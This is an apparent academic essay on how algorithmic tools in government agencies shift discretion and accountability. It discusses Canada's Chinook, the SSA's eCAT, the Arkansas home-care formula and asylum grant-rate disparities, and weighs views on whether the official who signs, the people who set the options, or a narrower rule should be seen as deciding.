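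In *Ana Karen Juarez Lopez v The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration*, a Federal Court case filed in 2025, Grammond found too little evidence that Chinook had unduly influenced the officer, or that the officer "did not really make the decision". His wording suggests that an applicant with better evidence might succeed, whereas on Brown's approach no evidence of this kind could have mattered.

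Such evidence is hard to get. Courts presume that an officer has considered everything in the file, and in *Mehrara* Justice Battista did not require the department to produce the officer's working notes from Chinook. He wrote that an officer's thoughts are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to a review of her reasons. But he warned the department that systematically deleting Chinook material could cause it problems in a later case. Daly concludes that critics of the technology would do better to file access-to-information requests and seek changes to the law. Moosapeta (2025) reports in *Refused applicants will now get more transparency from IRCC* that, since 29 July 2025, IRCC has included officers' notes with some refusal letters. Applicants previously had to ask for them.

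Even with full notes, the legal argument would have a gap, because the Chinook rulings establish who is legally responsible for a refusal but not how much of the thinking that person did. Suppose one officer reads a study plan, finds it vague, and inserts a stock sentence saying so, while another inserts the same sentence after glancing at the columns. If the plan really is vague, a court will probably uphold both refusals, and rightly, because the reasons fit the evidence, even though only the first officer formed a judgement about the plan.

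Prehar makes a related objection about the steps before the signature. A separate IRCC tool sorts applications by complexity and appears to approve the eligibility of the simplest ones automatically, while officers assess the others. An officer who signs at the end of this process has made only part of the decision.

### Judgement where the rules run out

The practical argument for the view is that no set of rules covers every case, so a rule-based system always leaves work that needs human judgement. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022), in *Digital Discretion*, looked for such work in Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people that was the first Swedish municipality to automate decisions on social assistance. Between 2017 and 2019 they held eleven interviews, mainly with politicians, managers and caseworkers, and read the responsible agency's internal reports.

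In Trelleborg, an applicant fills in an online form and meets a caseworker, who draws up a plan of activities to help him find work. A software robot, which the agency programmed from a film of a caseworker at work, then transfers his details into the case system, compares them with information from other agencies, and checks that he has an active plan. Approvals were fairly easy to program, but refusals were harder because there are many possible grounds and the agency has to justify each one. Caseworkers therefore continued to review complicated refusals and also handled appeals.

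This supports the claim that judgement survives, though some of it was exercised before the signature. The caseworker worked out what the applicant should do, and the robot checked only that he had an active plan. In Simon's terms, she supplied a premise for a decision she might never see.

However, the robot handled about 30% of digital applications entirely, and the view does not cover these because no official signed them. For the rest, Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen report that caseworkers kept final responsibility but that their role as decision makers had diminished. The caseworkers also understood that the system had relieved them of some responsibility for decisions. This is a problem for the view, which implies that automation leaves an official's responsibility unchanged. The study shows how staff saw their work in those years. The researchers did not interview applicants or check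 whether the decisions were fair.

In *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) expect discretion to accumulate wherever an algorithmic system leaves uncertainty. They build on the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state-owned industrial monopoly, where strict rules covered almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they acquired power that no rule had given them.

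They did no fieldwork of their own, but they apply the idea to three earlier studies:

- Christin found that judges in US criminal courts often ignored, manipulated or openly criticised the risk scores they received. Courts had no tradition of relying on such scores, so judges could dispute what they meant.
- Eubanks studied software in Los Angeles that ranked homeless people for housing. The agencies that entered applicants' survey answers interpreted them differently, and some staff were influenced by an applicant's attitude.
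- Gray and Suri studied online platforms where software assigns small jobs and checks the results. Workers could not overrule a rejection, so they had to work out for themselves, partly through private channels, what the software would accept.

Only the judges fit the claim that the signer decides. In Los Angeles, whoever filled in the survey had the discretion, and an official who approved the final match would have relied on answers that other people had already shaped. Judges are also unusually independent. The ICE officers described earlier had the legal power to release people too, yet releases fell by half when the agency changed its software. To support the view, evidence must therefore show that the person who signs still exercises judgement, not just that someone in the system does.

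### Why a person has to answer

Schmitz and Bryson (2025) make the moral argument in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They warn of what they call ethics sinks, structures in which responsibility disappears because people mistakenly assign it to something that cannot bear it. They argue that ethics sinks result from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution around it, and that AI does not make them inevitable.

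They argue that holding officials responsible works because people mind losing their jobs, status or freedom. A programmer can make a computer system respond to penalties, but its operators can just as easily switch off the response, erase the relevant memory or replace the system. Punishing the system would deter nobody, so responsibility has to rest with people.

Schmitz and Bryson suggest treating AI as part of the institution's structure, like its procedures and precedents, rather than simply as a tool. General-purpose systems that call on other services by themselves are no longer like a tool that someone picks up for one task. An official can cite a rule to justify what she did without making the rule responsible, and on their account she can cite a system's output in the same way.

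Defenders of this view can also argue that requiring an agency to name an officer, who may be questioned before a tribunal, gives it a reason to buy systems whose results its officers can defend. If the agency could instead tell a claimant that the system had refused her, she would have nobody to question.

The framework requires an agency to keep clear and just lines of human accountability, make sure people can verify the system's outputs, and avoid AI that would damage the agency's faithful execution of the law or the long-term stability it provides. People can verify outputs without understanding the model. For example, if a system highlights the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both documents to check. Schmitz and Bryson argue that such checks will remain feasible as long as laws and official decisions are in a form that people can read.

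This view is too optimistic about some kinds of preselection. To check a selection, an official has to open files she was not sent, and to check a summary, she has to read the original. Whether she can do so depends heavily on how many hours the agency will pay for.

The argument also shows only that some person must be held responsible. Schmitz and Bryson accept Bovens and Zouridis's point that discretion tends to move to system designers. Someone could agree with everything Schmitz and Bryson write about machines and still think that the official who signs is the wrong person to hold responsible.

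### Blame without control

Elish (2019), whose work Schmitz and Bryson discuss, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system that she barely controlled. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The benefits officer could easily end up in this position, since every refusal carries her name and not the project team's. Naming one responsible person stops the agency from blaming the machine, but may let it blame her instead.

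Schmitz and Bryson reply that an accountable person needs room to choose as well as something to lose, and that people in moral crumple zones have no such room. The remedy is to redesign the work so that officials have real choices, rather than to stop holding people responsible. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks human oversight must always produce scapegoats. But Schmitz and Bryson concede that a signature makes someone responsible only under the right conditions, so their answer can't support the view in offices that lack those conditions. Refusing to sign, the officer's last resort, does not help much either, because the family still goes without the money while the payment is unsigned.

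Elden (2026) describes a related problem, "misfired imputation", in which an institution holds someone responsible for a decision when that person can neither access nor contest the reasons that actually produced it. The officer in *Mehrara* came close to this. Chinook can display risk indicators, and she testified under cross-examination that she did not know what they were. Her not knowing did no harm in that case because no indicator appeared on the family's file. If one had, and she had relied on it, she would have had to answer for a warning she could not explain.

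The best reply is that officials have long relied on reasons they cannot follow. A benefits officer who receives a medical report can't reconstruct the diagnosis, yet few people would say that the doctor decided the claim. She can question the doctor, ask for a second opinion, or give the report little weight if the rest of the file contradicts it. She needs to be able to contest the doctor's reasons, which she can do without fully understanding them.

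The reply works when an official can weigh a risk score against other evidence, but not for the Australian aged-care delegate, who can have mistakes in the answers corrected yet cannot substitute a different level.

### What has to be true of the person who signs

The view holds as a claim about real authority only if officials can depart from the system and do so when a case calls for it. The law can permit them to depart, but they also need an option on the screen for doing so, enough time and information to notice that the system is wrong, and some assurance that a supervisor won't reverse their decision or punish them for it.

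It is harder to establish whether officials actually depart from the recommendations. An officer who accepts a hundred of them may have read every file and agreed each time, so a low override rate does not prove that she defers to the system. A better test is to change the recommendation for the same case. The decision is hers if she would pay the applicant whichever option the system highlighted; otherwise she is signing a choice that somebody else made.

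ICE's 2017 software change came close to such a test, although the agency altered several settings at once. The result counts against the view in that agency. IRCC could run a better-controlled test with Chinook by giving two groups of officers the same past applications, letting one group use the ready-made refusal reasons and having the other write its own, and comparing how often each group refuses.

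## The view that whoever sets the options decides

An experiment with Chinook's ready-made refusal reasons would measure their effect on the officers who use them. On a second view of delegated autonomy, it would also study the wrong people, because whoever wrote those reasons made a choice about a great many applications before any officer opened one. The argument has four steps:

1. An official can choose only among the files, outcomes and reasons that her system offers.
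2. Other people fix this offer before she opens a file, and it applies to every file.
3. A choice about how officials will treat a whole class of cases is a policy.
4. The people who fix the offer therefore make policy, although none of them signs a decision.

This conclusion is weaker than the claim that whoever sets the options decides. The project team left out the part-payment button, which ensured a wrong decision wherever part payment was right. In every other case, the benefits officer still chooses between paying and refusing. The people who set the options come close to deciding every case only where officials are offered a single outcome, as with the Australian home support levels. Even there, the level depends on the answers an assessor enters.

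### A line of reasoning that never reaches the court

Software can limit an official's reasons for a decision as well as the outcomes she can choose. Talbert's example is eCAT, the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which disability examiners must use when they first decide a claim. eCAT does not change the five-step test for disability set out in the regulations. Examiners work through the test on a series of screens with required fields, and the program turns their answers into a standard document, the Disability Determination Explanation. The design determines the order in which examiners consider the evidence, the options they see at each stage and the form of their explanation.

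With version 9.0, the SSA changed the program so that examiners could no longer inadvertently use Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a determination. Medical-vocational rules combine a claimant's medical limits with facts such as age and work history. A staff notice, Administrative Message 14056, accompanied the new version, but the agency did not amend the regulation. Talbert concludes that, by reconfiguring a tool, the SSA had changed how a legal standard worked across all cases.

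The word "inadvertently" suggests that the agency thought it was preventing a mistake. If examiners were never supposed to base a determination on this rule, the change removed no discretion. Talbert gives no figures for how many claims it affected. He considers ICE's removal of the "release" recommendation the stronger example because it eliminated an outcome.

His argument about the record doesn't depend on Rule 204.00. Suppose the law allows an examiner to reason about a claim in either of two ways, and the software supports only the one that leads to refusal. The explanation will then contain sound reasons for refusing and no sign that the examiner could have reasoned differently. The Canadian applicants in *Safarian* and *Mehrara* won because the officers' reasons did not fit the evidence. Here they do, so a court that compares them with the file will find nothing wrong. The claimant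 can't challenge the missing reasoning either, since nobody asked the examiner for it.

In practice, eCAT is less restrictive than this. In an archived instruction, the Social Security Administration told examiners to use an eCAT text box to explain how they had considered "borderline age", which arises when a claimant is nearly old enough for a more favourable rule. Examiners can presumably enter other arguments in a text box too, though they have to think of them without a prompt. The instruction also included separate directions for users of another system, so some examiners were not using eCAT at the time.

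Appeals limit the damage further. A claimant who appeals far enough gets a new decision from an administrative law judge, and a federal court then mainly reviews the judge's reasoning. The gap in the record probably matters most for people who give up after the first refusal, whose cases never reach a court.

### When a design change is a rule

The duty of US agencies to give public notice of a binding rule and invite comments does not cover rules about an agency's own organisation and procedure, and an agency could argue that its software only organises the work. Talbert replies that courts ask whether an agency's action constrains discretion across cases in practice, whatever the agency calls it. He would treat a software design as a possible rule when three conditions hold together:

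- Officials must use the system for decisions that affect benefits, liberty or another legally protected interest.
- Its design limits the lawful lines of reasoning open to them across cases.
- That design shapes the official record on which a court relies.

In his view, an agency that meets these conditions should disclose the logic that opens or closes options, any fixed order of steps, and the features that shape the record, but it need not publish its source code. If a later change substantially alters the available reasoning or significantly affects the distribution of outcomes, the agency should consider whether the change requires public notice and comment. Minor changes to the interface, workflow or thresholds would not require this step.

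The missing part-payment button would probably pass this test, but the thirty applications that never reached the officer's screen would not, because selecting files does not limit how she may reason about the ones she receives. An optional summary would fail the first condition. The test therefore fits options on a screen much better than it fits selection and summarising, which officials find harder to notice.

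The third condition, which Talbert relies on to keep the test narrow, might also reward secrecy. An agency that kept a risk score out of the official file could argue that the score had not shaped the record. A better condition might be that the design influenced the decision, whether or not the record shows it.

### Who set the hours in Arkansas

In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) make a broader objection. US legislatures give agencies wide powers, and courts defer to agencies' judgement, largely because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to particular problems. An agency that relies on software its officials can neither explain nor adapt gives up the qualities that justified its power. Calo and Citron think this would be a problem even if every claimant received a fair procedure.

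The leading example for this view is home care for disabled people in Arkansas. Before 2016, a nurse interviewed each person, filled in a 286-question survey and set the weekly hours of care, up to a maximum of 56. The state's Department of Human Services then adopted an algorithm that sorted people into tiers with fixed hours. Administrators said that a computer would be cheaper and would not show favouritism. The residents who sued said they had lost an average of 43% of their hours. One person who had lost a foot was recorded as having no foot problems, which reduced the calculated need for help.

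At the federal trial, the residents' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked the algorithm's author to work out one plaintiff's case by hand. He found a mistake that nobody in the department had caught. This supports the claim about lost expertise, because the nurses had at least been able to explain their own assessments.

But the limit on weekly hours changed too. Under the old programmes, according to Legal Aid, people could receive up to 48 or 56 hours a week, depending on their age. Arkansas Online's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that after 2016 most could receive fewer than 40. Nurses working under the new limit would also have had to cut some people's hours, so the 43% doesn't measure the effect of replacing their judgement.

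Who set the options is also hard to say. A non-profit coalition, InterRAI, licensed the algorithm, a software vendor put it into operation, and the department chose to use it. When a state judge barred the formula in May 2018, Legal Aid argued that nurses could go back to deciding the hours. A federal official replied that his agency, which oversees Medicaid, "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". The federal government normally paid about 70% of the programme's cost and could withhold the money, Arkansas Online reports. If the official was right, the department itself had few methods to choose from. De Liban disputed his reading, saying that federal regulations did not require an algorithm.

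In Idaho, lawyers questioned state employees about a similar tool for allocating care. Calo and Citron quote one of the lawyers, who recalled that "everybody was pointing around in a circle". Applying the second view requires some way to identify who set the options. One possibility is to look for the nearest person who could have added the missing option. In the benefits office, this may be the project manager. In Arkansas, it may have been a department head who could have asked the federal agency to approve another method.

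Arkansas is an extreme case of delegated autonomy because nobody chose the hours once the algorithm was in use. Calo and Citron acknowledge that the systems people challenge in court are presumably among the worst, although these cases may also be only a small part of the problem. They also accept that officials could, in principle, learn how their systems work and buy ones that leave room for discretion. They doubt that agencies will do this, but their evidence comes mostly from state-level disputes and does not show how common the failure is.

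### Delegation and agency laundering

People who set options may also use the system to avoid answering for their choices. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call this agency laundering, by analogy with money laundering. In their example, a university department chair wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it. To avoid the anger of its teachers, he appoints a committee he knows will vote against the subject. When the teachers complain, he says the committee decided.

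Their definition has five parts. Someone is morally responsible for an area, such as the curriculum. He ensures that another person, process or body helps cause what happens there. He attributes to it some morally relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability. Doing so obscures how much he contributed, and so he fails to account adequately for events for which he is responsible.

The last part separates laundering from honest delegation. A second chair might expect any committee to abolish the subject but appoint one anyway because he believes the department should be governed democratically. He can truthfully explain why he delegated, and he owes the teachers nothing more. Similarly, a ministry that says it left out part payment to save programming costs has set the options, perhaps badly, but has not laundered anything.

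The Arkansas case partly fits the definition. An administrator told a local television station that the algorithm "uses objective standards" and makes consistent decisions, which credits it with the kind of quality the definition requires. Officials also could not explain how the system worked. But the department openly gave its reasons for adopting it. A case can count as laundering even without proof that officials planned to hide behind the software. Rubel and colleagues call Facebook's anti-Semitic advertising categories a clear case, although the company said it had never anticipated them.

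The definition covers people as well as software, so an agency can launder a choice through the official who signs. If the agency answers complaints about its two-button screen by saying that a trained officer decided every case, her signature serves the same purpose as the committee's vote. The agency could then use the first view, which treats her as the decision-maker, to avoid explaining why a button is missing.

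### Reviewing the end of a chain

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, describes an "oversight fallacy" in which an agency attaches accountability to visible outcomes, although the important judgements are made earlier, in choosing a system's objectives, data and trade-offs. The Loop's *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles* similarly warns that human review may come too late if an algorithm has already structured the options and defined the categories.

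Santoro's main example is an imaginary city that buys a single system to manage traffic, energy, sanitation, public safety and budgets. The city later lets the system set its own intermediate objectives. Investment shifts towards neighbourhoods that already perform well. Police patrol more where the records show more incidents, and so record more incidents there. Each output is reasonable given the objectives, so an official who reviews them one at a time has little reason to object. Together, however, the outputs widen existing disparities. Santoro distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as never deciding how much fairness between neighbourhoods should count against efficiency.

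He concedes that older decision-support tools, which flagged risks, summarised files or ranked options, kept the human reviewer accountable because her judgement remained distinct. This seems too generous, since ICE's tool strongly affected releases even though it only made recommendations. A system can select files and absorb uncertainty without being able to learn.

Systems that learn raise a problem for the second view's argument, which assumes that somebody fixed the options in advance. If the city's software revises its priorities every month, its designers chose the process that produced this month's priorities but may never have considered the priorities themselves. They can still be at fault for letting the process run, but that doesn't mean they decided what it produced.

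Anca-Monica Ardeleanu's theory helps explain why both views can seem right. In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, she divides administrative authority into legal, epistemic (concerning knowledge), discretionary and accountability dimensions. She also distinguishes human, hybrid and algorithmic models of authority. The Canadian judges looked at the legal dimension, in which the officer's position had not changed, while Talbert and Santoro focus mainly on knowledge and discretion.

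Ardeleanu concludes that officials and algorithmic systems share authority, but she also says that an algorithm cannot hold authority because it has no legal standing. The second view avoids this difficulty by assigning the system's share to the people who built or ordered it, much as the EU's Court of Justice did with credit scores in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment.

A system can also define the problem officials are supposed to solve. *AI public value creation* (Cordella and Gualdi, 2026) studies SISFOH, which classifies households in Peru to determine who is eligible for social support. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* explains that the system has to represent poverty as data to do this. An official can then apply the classification correctly without asking whether it captures what her government means by poverty.

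Cordella and Gualdi argue that definitions like this can turn one government's provisional idea of who deserves help into infrastructure that later governments find hard to revise. By then, the people who set the options may have left office, and their successors may treat the categories as technical facts. Cordella and Gualdi claim only that this potentially insulates welfare policy from political negotiation, and a study of one system can't support a stronger claim. A law that defines poverty can also outlive the politicians who passed it, but they had to pass it in public.

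### Paper forms and staff memos

The obvious objection to the second view is that agencies have always set their officials' options. A paper form with two boxes offers no third outcome, and a memo can require every officer to refuse a certain kind of claim. The SSA had a standard form for recording a claimant's mental capacity for work, and the Arkansas nurses filled in 286 answers before awarding any hours. *Algorithmic formalization* (Cordella and Gualdi, 2025) replies that algorithms create a new kind of formalisation that fundamentally alters administrative work. Whether they do depends on how software differs from paper, and defenders of the second view usually point to four differences.

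Scale is the least convincing reason to treat software differently from forms and memos. A national form reaches every applicant, whereas Chinook started as a spreadsheet that a group of officers made for themselves. Central software does allow faster changes. ICE could alter its recommendations for all officers on the same day, while a memo takes effect only as people read it and change their habits. But not every system allows this, and the speed of a change doesn't make it larger.

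Programs that use fixed rules do apply them more uniformly than people. Two nurses can read the same memo differently, but the Arkansas formula gave the same hours for the same answers. The answers may still vary, as they did in Los Angeles, where agencies interpreted the housing survey differently. A system that learns as it goes loses this uniformity, and a language model has less of it because it may treat similar interviews differently.

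Officials usually cannot adjust shared software, but clerks could not redesign printed forms either, so it is more useful to compare how easily each can give an answer the designers did not foresee. On paper, the benefits officer could cross out both boxes and write "pay half", although the payments office might send the form back. On a screen without a text box, she cannot enter that answer. This difference exists only in systems with hard limits. Austrian advisers could correct the group the algorithm assigned, and Canadian officers can rewrite Chinook's reasons. According to De Liban, Arkansas had used an electronic assessment tool before 2016 while letting nurses set the hours. The nurses lost their discretion because the department decided to make the result binding.

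Records also vary in how clearly they show that an option was missing. A court can see from a printed form with two boxes that there was no third, while eCAT's explanation can omit a route that the program blocked. But an unpublished memo may also be missing from the case file, and some software leaves better evidence than paper does. Hausman could date the change at ICE to a single day because he had the agency's data. De Liban discovered many of the Arkansas errors by comparing the code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people.

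None of the four differences therefore holds for every system. The one with the most serious consequences is that officers cannot enter an answer the system did not foresee. A memo restricts officers only if they obey it. An officer who defies a memo and pays half a claim makes a decision that somebody has to accept or reverse, and a dispute about it may bring the memo to light. If the software has no button for paying half, the officer cannot make that decision in the first place.

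Agencies may still be able to steer officials who are free to depart from an instruction. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2023), in *Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Employment*, describe how the SSA began in 2010 to give administrative law judges new training, new decision-support tools and direct feedback on common errors. Around that time, the share of claims that succeeded at a hearing fell by 22 percentage points. The timing does not prove that these measures caused the fall, and because several were introduced together, the figure does not isolate the effect of the tools. Still, the fall is a reason not to assume that software is the only powerful way to influence officials.

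The objection refutes the claim that preselection is new, but it is a much weaker defense of the people who set the options. US courts may treat a memo that binds officials across cases as a rule that needed public notice, so comparing software to a memo does not show that the software is exempt from that requirement.

Even when a court treats a formula as a rule, people may gain little. The Arkansas judge who barred the algorithm in May 2018 objected that the department had adopted it without adequate notice. Within days the department issued an emergency rule for the same method, and the judge suspended the rule and found the department in contempt. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the state's Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in April 2019, holding that the department had properly adopted the emergency rule. The law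 on rulemaking governed how the department could adopt its formula but did not require it to give the nurses back their say over the hours.

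## The view that narrower discretion is an improvement

The Arkansas rulings did not settle whether the nurses should have regained their discretion. People who hold a third view of delegated autonomy would say not necessarily. They can accept that the system, or whoever configured it, controls much of the outcome. But they think officials with wide discretion treat similar people so differently that steering the officials' decisions is often an improvement. They compare a system with the officials an agency actually employs, not with an ideal official who has unlimited time and no prejudices.

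### How far officials differ

Measuring unequal treatment requires officials who decide similar cases. US asylum offices and immigration courts come close to meeting this condition because a clerk assigns each application at random. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. They compared colleagues in the same office who had each handled many applicants from the same country. In one regional office, some officers granted no Chinese claims while others granted up to 68%. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%.

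If those two Miami judges received similar cases, they would have disagreed about at least 83 of every 100 applicants. If each claim has one right answer, one of the judges is wrong whenever they disagree, so together they would have made at least 83 mistakes in 200 decisions, an average error rate of over 41%. The figures alone don't show which judge made more of them. This pair is the most extreme, but half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians more than 50% above or below the court's average.

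The gaps between judges have persisted. TRAC, a nonprofit project that analyses US government data, found New York judges denying between 9.5% and 91.6% of asylum claims in 2007. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports grant rates there from 2.6% to 92.4% in the six years to August 2025, and from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco. These are raw rates, and some judges hear more cases of detained people than others. Grant rates also fell during the period, so a judge appointed late in it would have a lower rate for that reason alone. These differences probably explain some of a 90-point gap, but hardly most of it.

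None of this shows that software would help. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues proposed better training and more effective, independent appeals, not quotas for adjudicators. Software can also reduce mistakes without preselecting options. After a disability judge has chosen an outcome, the Social Security Administration's Insight program checks the draft decision for errors such as citations of regulations that don't exist.

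### Comparing systems with the present process

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and his co-author Alicia Lai make the most systematic case for the view in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022). They describe human decision-making as a kind of algorithm and ask whether it works better than the digital kind. They observe that officials forget things, get tired, favour evidence that confirms their existing beliefs, and judge people partly by race and gender. In groups, officials suppress dissent to preserve a consensus or leave the work to others.

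Much of this comes from general psychology, and the main examples in *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022), another paper by Coglianese and Lai, have little in common with the work of a benefits office. They include the Challenger launch and the Bay of Pigs invasion, and Coglianese and Lai don't claim that AI would have prevented either. A more relevant study they cite, on water pollution, estimated that using machine learning to choose which industrial sites to inspect could increase the number of violators found by as much as 600%. This is a projection, but it concerns preselection directly because inspectors would still judge each site they visited.

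Coglianese and Lai would not let an agency automate a task unless it at least roughly met four conditions:

- It has the money, staff and computing power to build, test and oversee the system.
- It can state the goal precisely enough to write it as mathematics, including how much accuracy it would give up for more equal outcomes.
- It has plenty of data on similar, repeated events.
- The data fit the people to whom the system will apply, and continue to fit as circumstances change.

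The agency must then show that the tool would improve on the present process, taking into account its speed, its accuracy, and its effects on applicants and society. Coglianese and Lai suggest running the tool alongside officials for a time and publishing the validation data. The Australian aged-care tool would have done badly by this standard, because its trials used earlier versions of the tool and took place under earlier legislation.

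Engstrom (2024), who calls himself a realist rather than an apologist, replies to critics of government algorithms in *The Automated State*. He points out that many of the notorious failures involved simple if-then programs, often in agencies without the staff to oversee them. He also objects to holding algorithms to standards that the law has never applied to officials. If only automated systems need elaborate testing, agencies have a reason to keep their present methods, even bad ones. For example, police without data to guide their patrols fall back on hunches, which can be more biased than a prediction.

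Engstrom concedes that the critics' concerns still have substantial force, and he expects both success stories and horror stories. His argument therefore supports comparing each system with what it replaces, but it doesn't establish a presumption in favour of narrowing discretion.

### A threshold that an agency can test

A written rule can also be tested before it is adopted and corrected afterward, even if it is no more accurate than an official's judgment. Suppose the benefits agency is considering refusing hardship payments to anyone with savings above $1,000. It can apply this threshold to last year's files, count the people who would lose payments, and compare the result with a threshold of $1,500. If it adopts the $1,000 threshold and a tribunal later finds it too low, the agency can change it for every future applicant and search its records for the people it has already refused.

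An officer may be harder on young men without knowing it, and still give honest reasons for every refusal. Her manager can't test for this by changing an applicant's sex and asking her to decide again, because she can't judge the same case afresh. Retraining her would not change her colleagues' habits. Coglianese and Lai therefore suggest that a shared algorithm may be easier to fix than many officials. Engstrom describes algorithmic tools as "perfectible at scale", but accepts that they can also be biased at scale.

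*Refugee Roulette* shows that officials' habits can be inspected. It found that the chance of winning asylum varied strongly with the judge's gender and earlier career, and with the quality of the applicant's lawyer. But these patterns across many judges don't show which facts sway a particular judge, and an agency that told her to grant more claims would be interfering with her independence.

### Errors that repeat

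A consistent rule also repeats its mistakes. Suppose officials wrongly refuse a benefit to 15% of eligible applicants, more or less at random, while a formula wrongly refuses only 10%, but always people with irregular earnings. The formula does better on first applications. But if everyone who was refused applies again, and officials' cases go to a different official, only 15% of the 15%, or about 2%, will still be without the benefit under the officials, while the formula will refuse the same 10% again.

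Defenders of the view can reply that systematic errors are easier to find and that the agency can fix them for everyone by changing the formula. The second application would also be less useful than the example assumes if officials share a prejudice. The reply is persuasive where someone is looking for such patterns, but in Arkansas it took a lawsuit to expose a mistake in the formula.

Agreement among officials can prove very little, as recent asylum decisions show. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports a national grant rate of 5.5% for June 2026. At that rate, judges who grant at least half of their claims can have decided at most 11% of the month's cases, so most decisions must have come from judges with low grant rates. The decline began under President Biden, but under President Trump the government also replaced much of the bench.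 Over two fiscal years, 279 judges were dismissed or resigned, about 38% of the number employed before. Schuettler's *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* (2025) reports that the judges dismissed in New York on 1 December 2025 had granted asylum 85.5% of the time on average.

If every judge refused every claim, their decisions would be perfectly consistent. Less variation between judges is therefore evidence of improvement only when someone has also checked whether their decisions are right.

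### Predicting the wrong thing

Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, state that algorithms generally outperform people at forecasting and at pursuing a specified goal. But that goal may differ from the question an official must legally decide. For example, a model trained on past asylum rulings predicts how judges usually rule, while a judge has to determine whether this applicant faces persecution.

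Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, illustrates the difference between predicting and establishing a past fact with a screensaver that is blue 90% of the time. That figure is a good basis for guessing the screen's colour tomorrow, but a poor way to establish whether it was blue at 9:33 last night, when a witness was looking at it. Many disputes before agencies concern specific past events, such as what a manager said to an employee.

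Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more broadly that turning a person's circumstances into data gives more weight to whatever is easy to measure, and so changes the decision itself. They see human and machine decisions as different in kind, rather than as worse and better versions of the same thing. If so, a system's lower error rate on its own kind of decision doesn't show that it decides better than a person.

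Coglianese and Lai's second condition partly answers this, because it rules out automation where an agency can't define its goal precisely. Officials also substitute one question for another. In *Allentown Mack* (1998), a case Bell discusses, the members of the US labour board said an employer needed only a reasonable doubt about a union's majority support, but in practice they required proof that the union had lost it. The Supreme Court held that this violated basic principles of adjudication.

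Such a substitution would be easier to spot with a written savings threshold, which anyone could compare with the statute, than with a model that learns its own criteria. Bell argues that even an agency head can't reliably tell what policy such a model is applying.

### Rules that outsiders cannot read

The Home Office's refusal to disclose the rules behind its immigration tool is a particular problem for this view. An agency can still test a savings threshold that it keeps secret, but applicants have to trust that it has done so. Bell thinks US freedom-of-information law probably allows an agency to withhold a vendor's proprietary algorithm.

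Coglianese and Lai recommend that agencies secure contractual rights to disclose enough information about the algorithm, its data and its validation. But they also argue that an agency can probably satisfy its legal duty to give reasons by explaining in general terms how the algorithm works and what data it uses. A refused applicant could read such an explanation and still not know what the threshold was, let alone whether it was set too low. The explanation they consider legally sufficient therefore provides much less of the openness that makes a written rule attractive.

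Engstrom adds that publishing how an enforcement tool works would help lawbreakers avoid it, though he thinks transparency may make more sense for welfare benefits. This seems right, because an agency has some reason to hide how it selects tax returns for audit but much less to hide how it calculates a hardship payment. Where secrecy is justified, an independent auditor could still test the rule. If nobody independent can test it, outsiders have only statistics about outcomes, which they could also collect about officials' decisions.

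### Attention to the individual

Some decisions seem to call for judging the person rather than the category. In 1960 the US aviation regulator barred anyone aged 60 or over from flying as an airline pilot, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. Bell notes that many of the barred pilots had a far lower risk than many younger ones, and that checking each pilot's medical records would have identified them.

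A rule that takes more facts into account will usually misjudge fewer people. But the extra facts may have no obvious connection to the decision. Bell imagines a model that finds a link between truck drivers' accidents and their credit scores, genetic markers and family history of alcohol abuse. A careful driver could then lose her licence because of facts she could not change by driving better.

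Defenders of the view can also reply that discretion doesn't guarantee individual attention. A judge with a fixed suspicion of Colombian claims may hold a hearing for every applicant without listening to any of them. This is a fair reply to anyone who would leave officials alone. It is less convincing where a mechanical rule leaves out a relevant fact that even an inattentive official would notice. An agency could let officials override the rule in unusual cases, but Bell warns that this may bring back the inconsistency the rule was meant to remove. Overrides also help only if officials choose the right cases.

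### Adopting the rule openly

The Social Security Administration narrowed its judges' discretion through a public process. In 1978, facing criticism for backlogs and inconsistent decisions, it adopted the medical-vocational rules, a grid that gives a yes or no for each combination of age, education and capacity for physical work. It first published the proposal and invited comments, and it had to answer critics who objected that the grid might disadvantage young people, ignore local job conditions and treat everyone as an average man. The Supreme Court upheld the grid in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). Engstrom explains that such a rule is compatible with due process as long as claimants can present evidence about themselves before a judge applies it.

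The grid did not make disability decisions uniform. Engstrom reports that, more than three decades after its adoption, some judges grant benefits 10% of the time and others 90%. One likely reason is that before judges look up the answer, they still have to decide how much a claimant can do, and the grid does not remove their differences at that step.

But claimants could at least read the grid, object to it and challenge it in court. When the agency later changed eCAT so that examiners could no longer use one of the grid's rules to direct a determination, it issued only a staff notice.

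An agency that wants to narrow its officials' discretion with less scrutiny has an incentive to call its tool advisory and let an official sign the decisions. Coglianese and Lai observe that tools which only inform an official are less likely to attract controversy or lawsuits than those that set a default or make the decision. They say that public notice and consultation will often be appropriate for defaults and decisions with high stakes.

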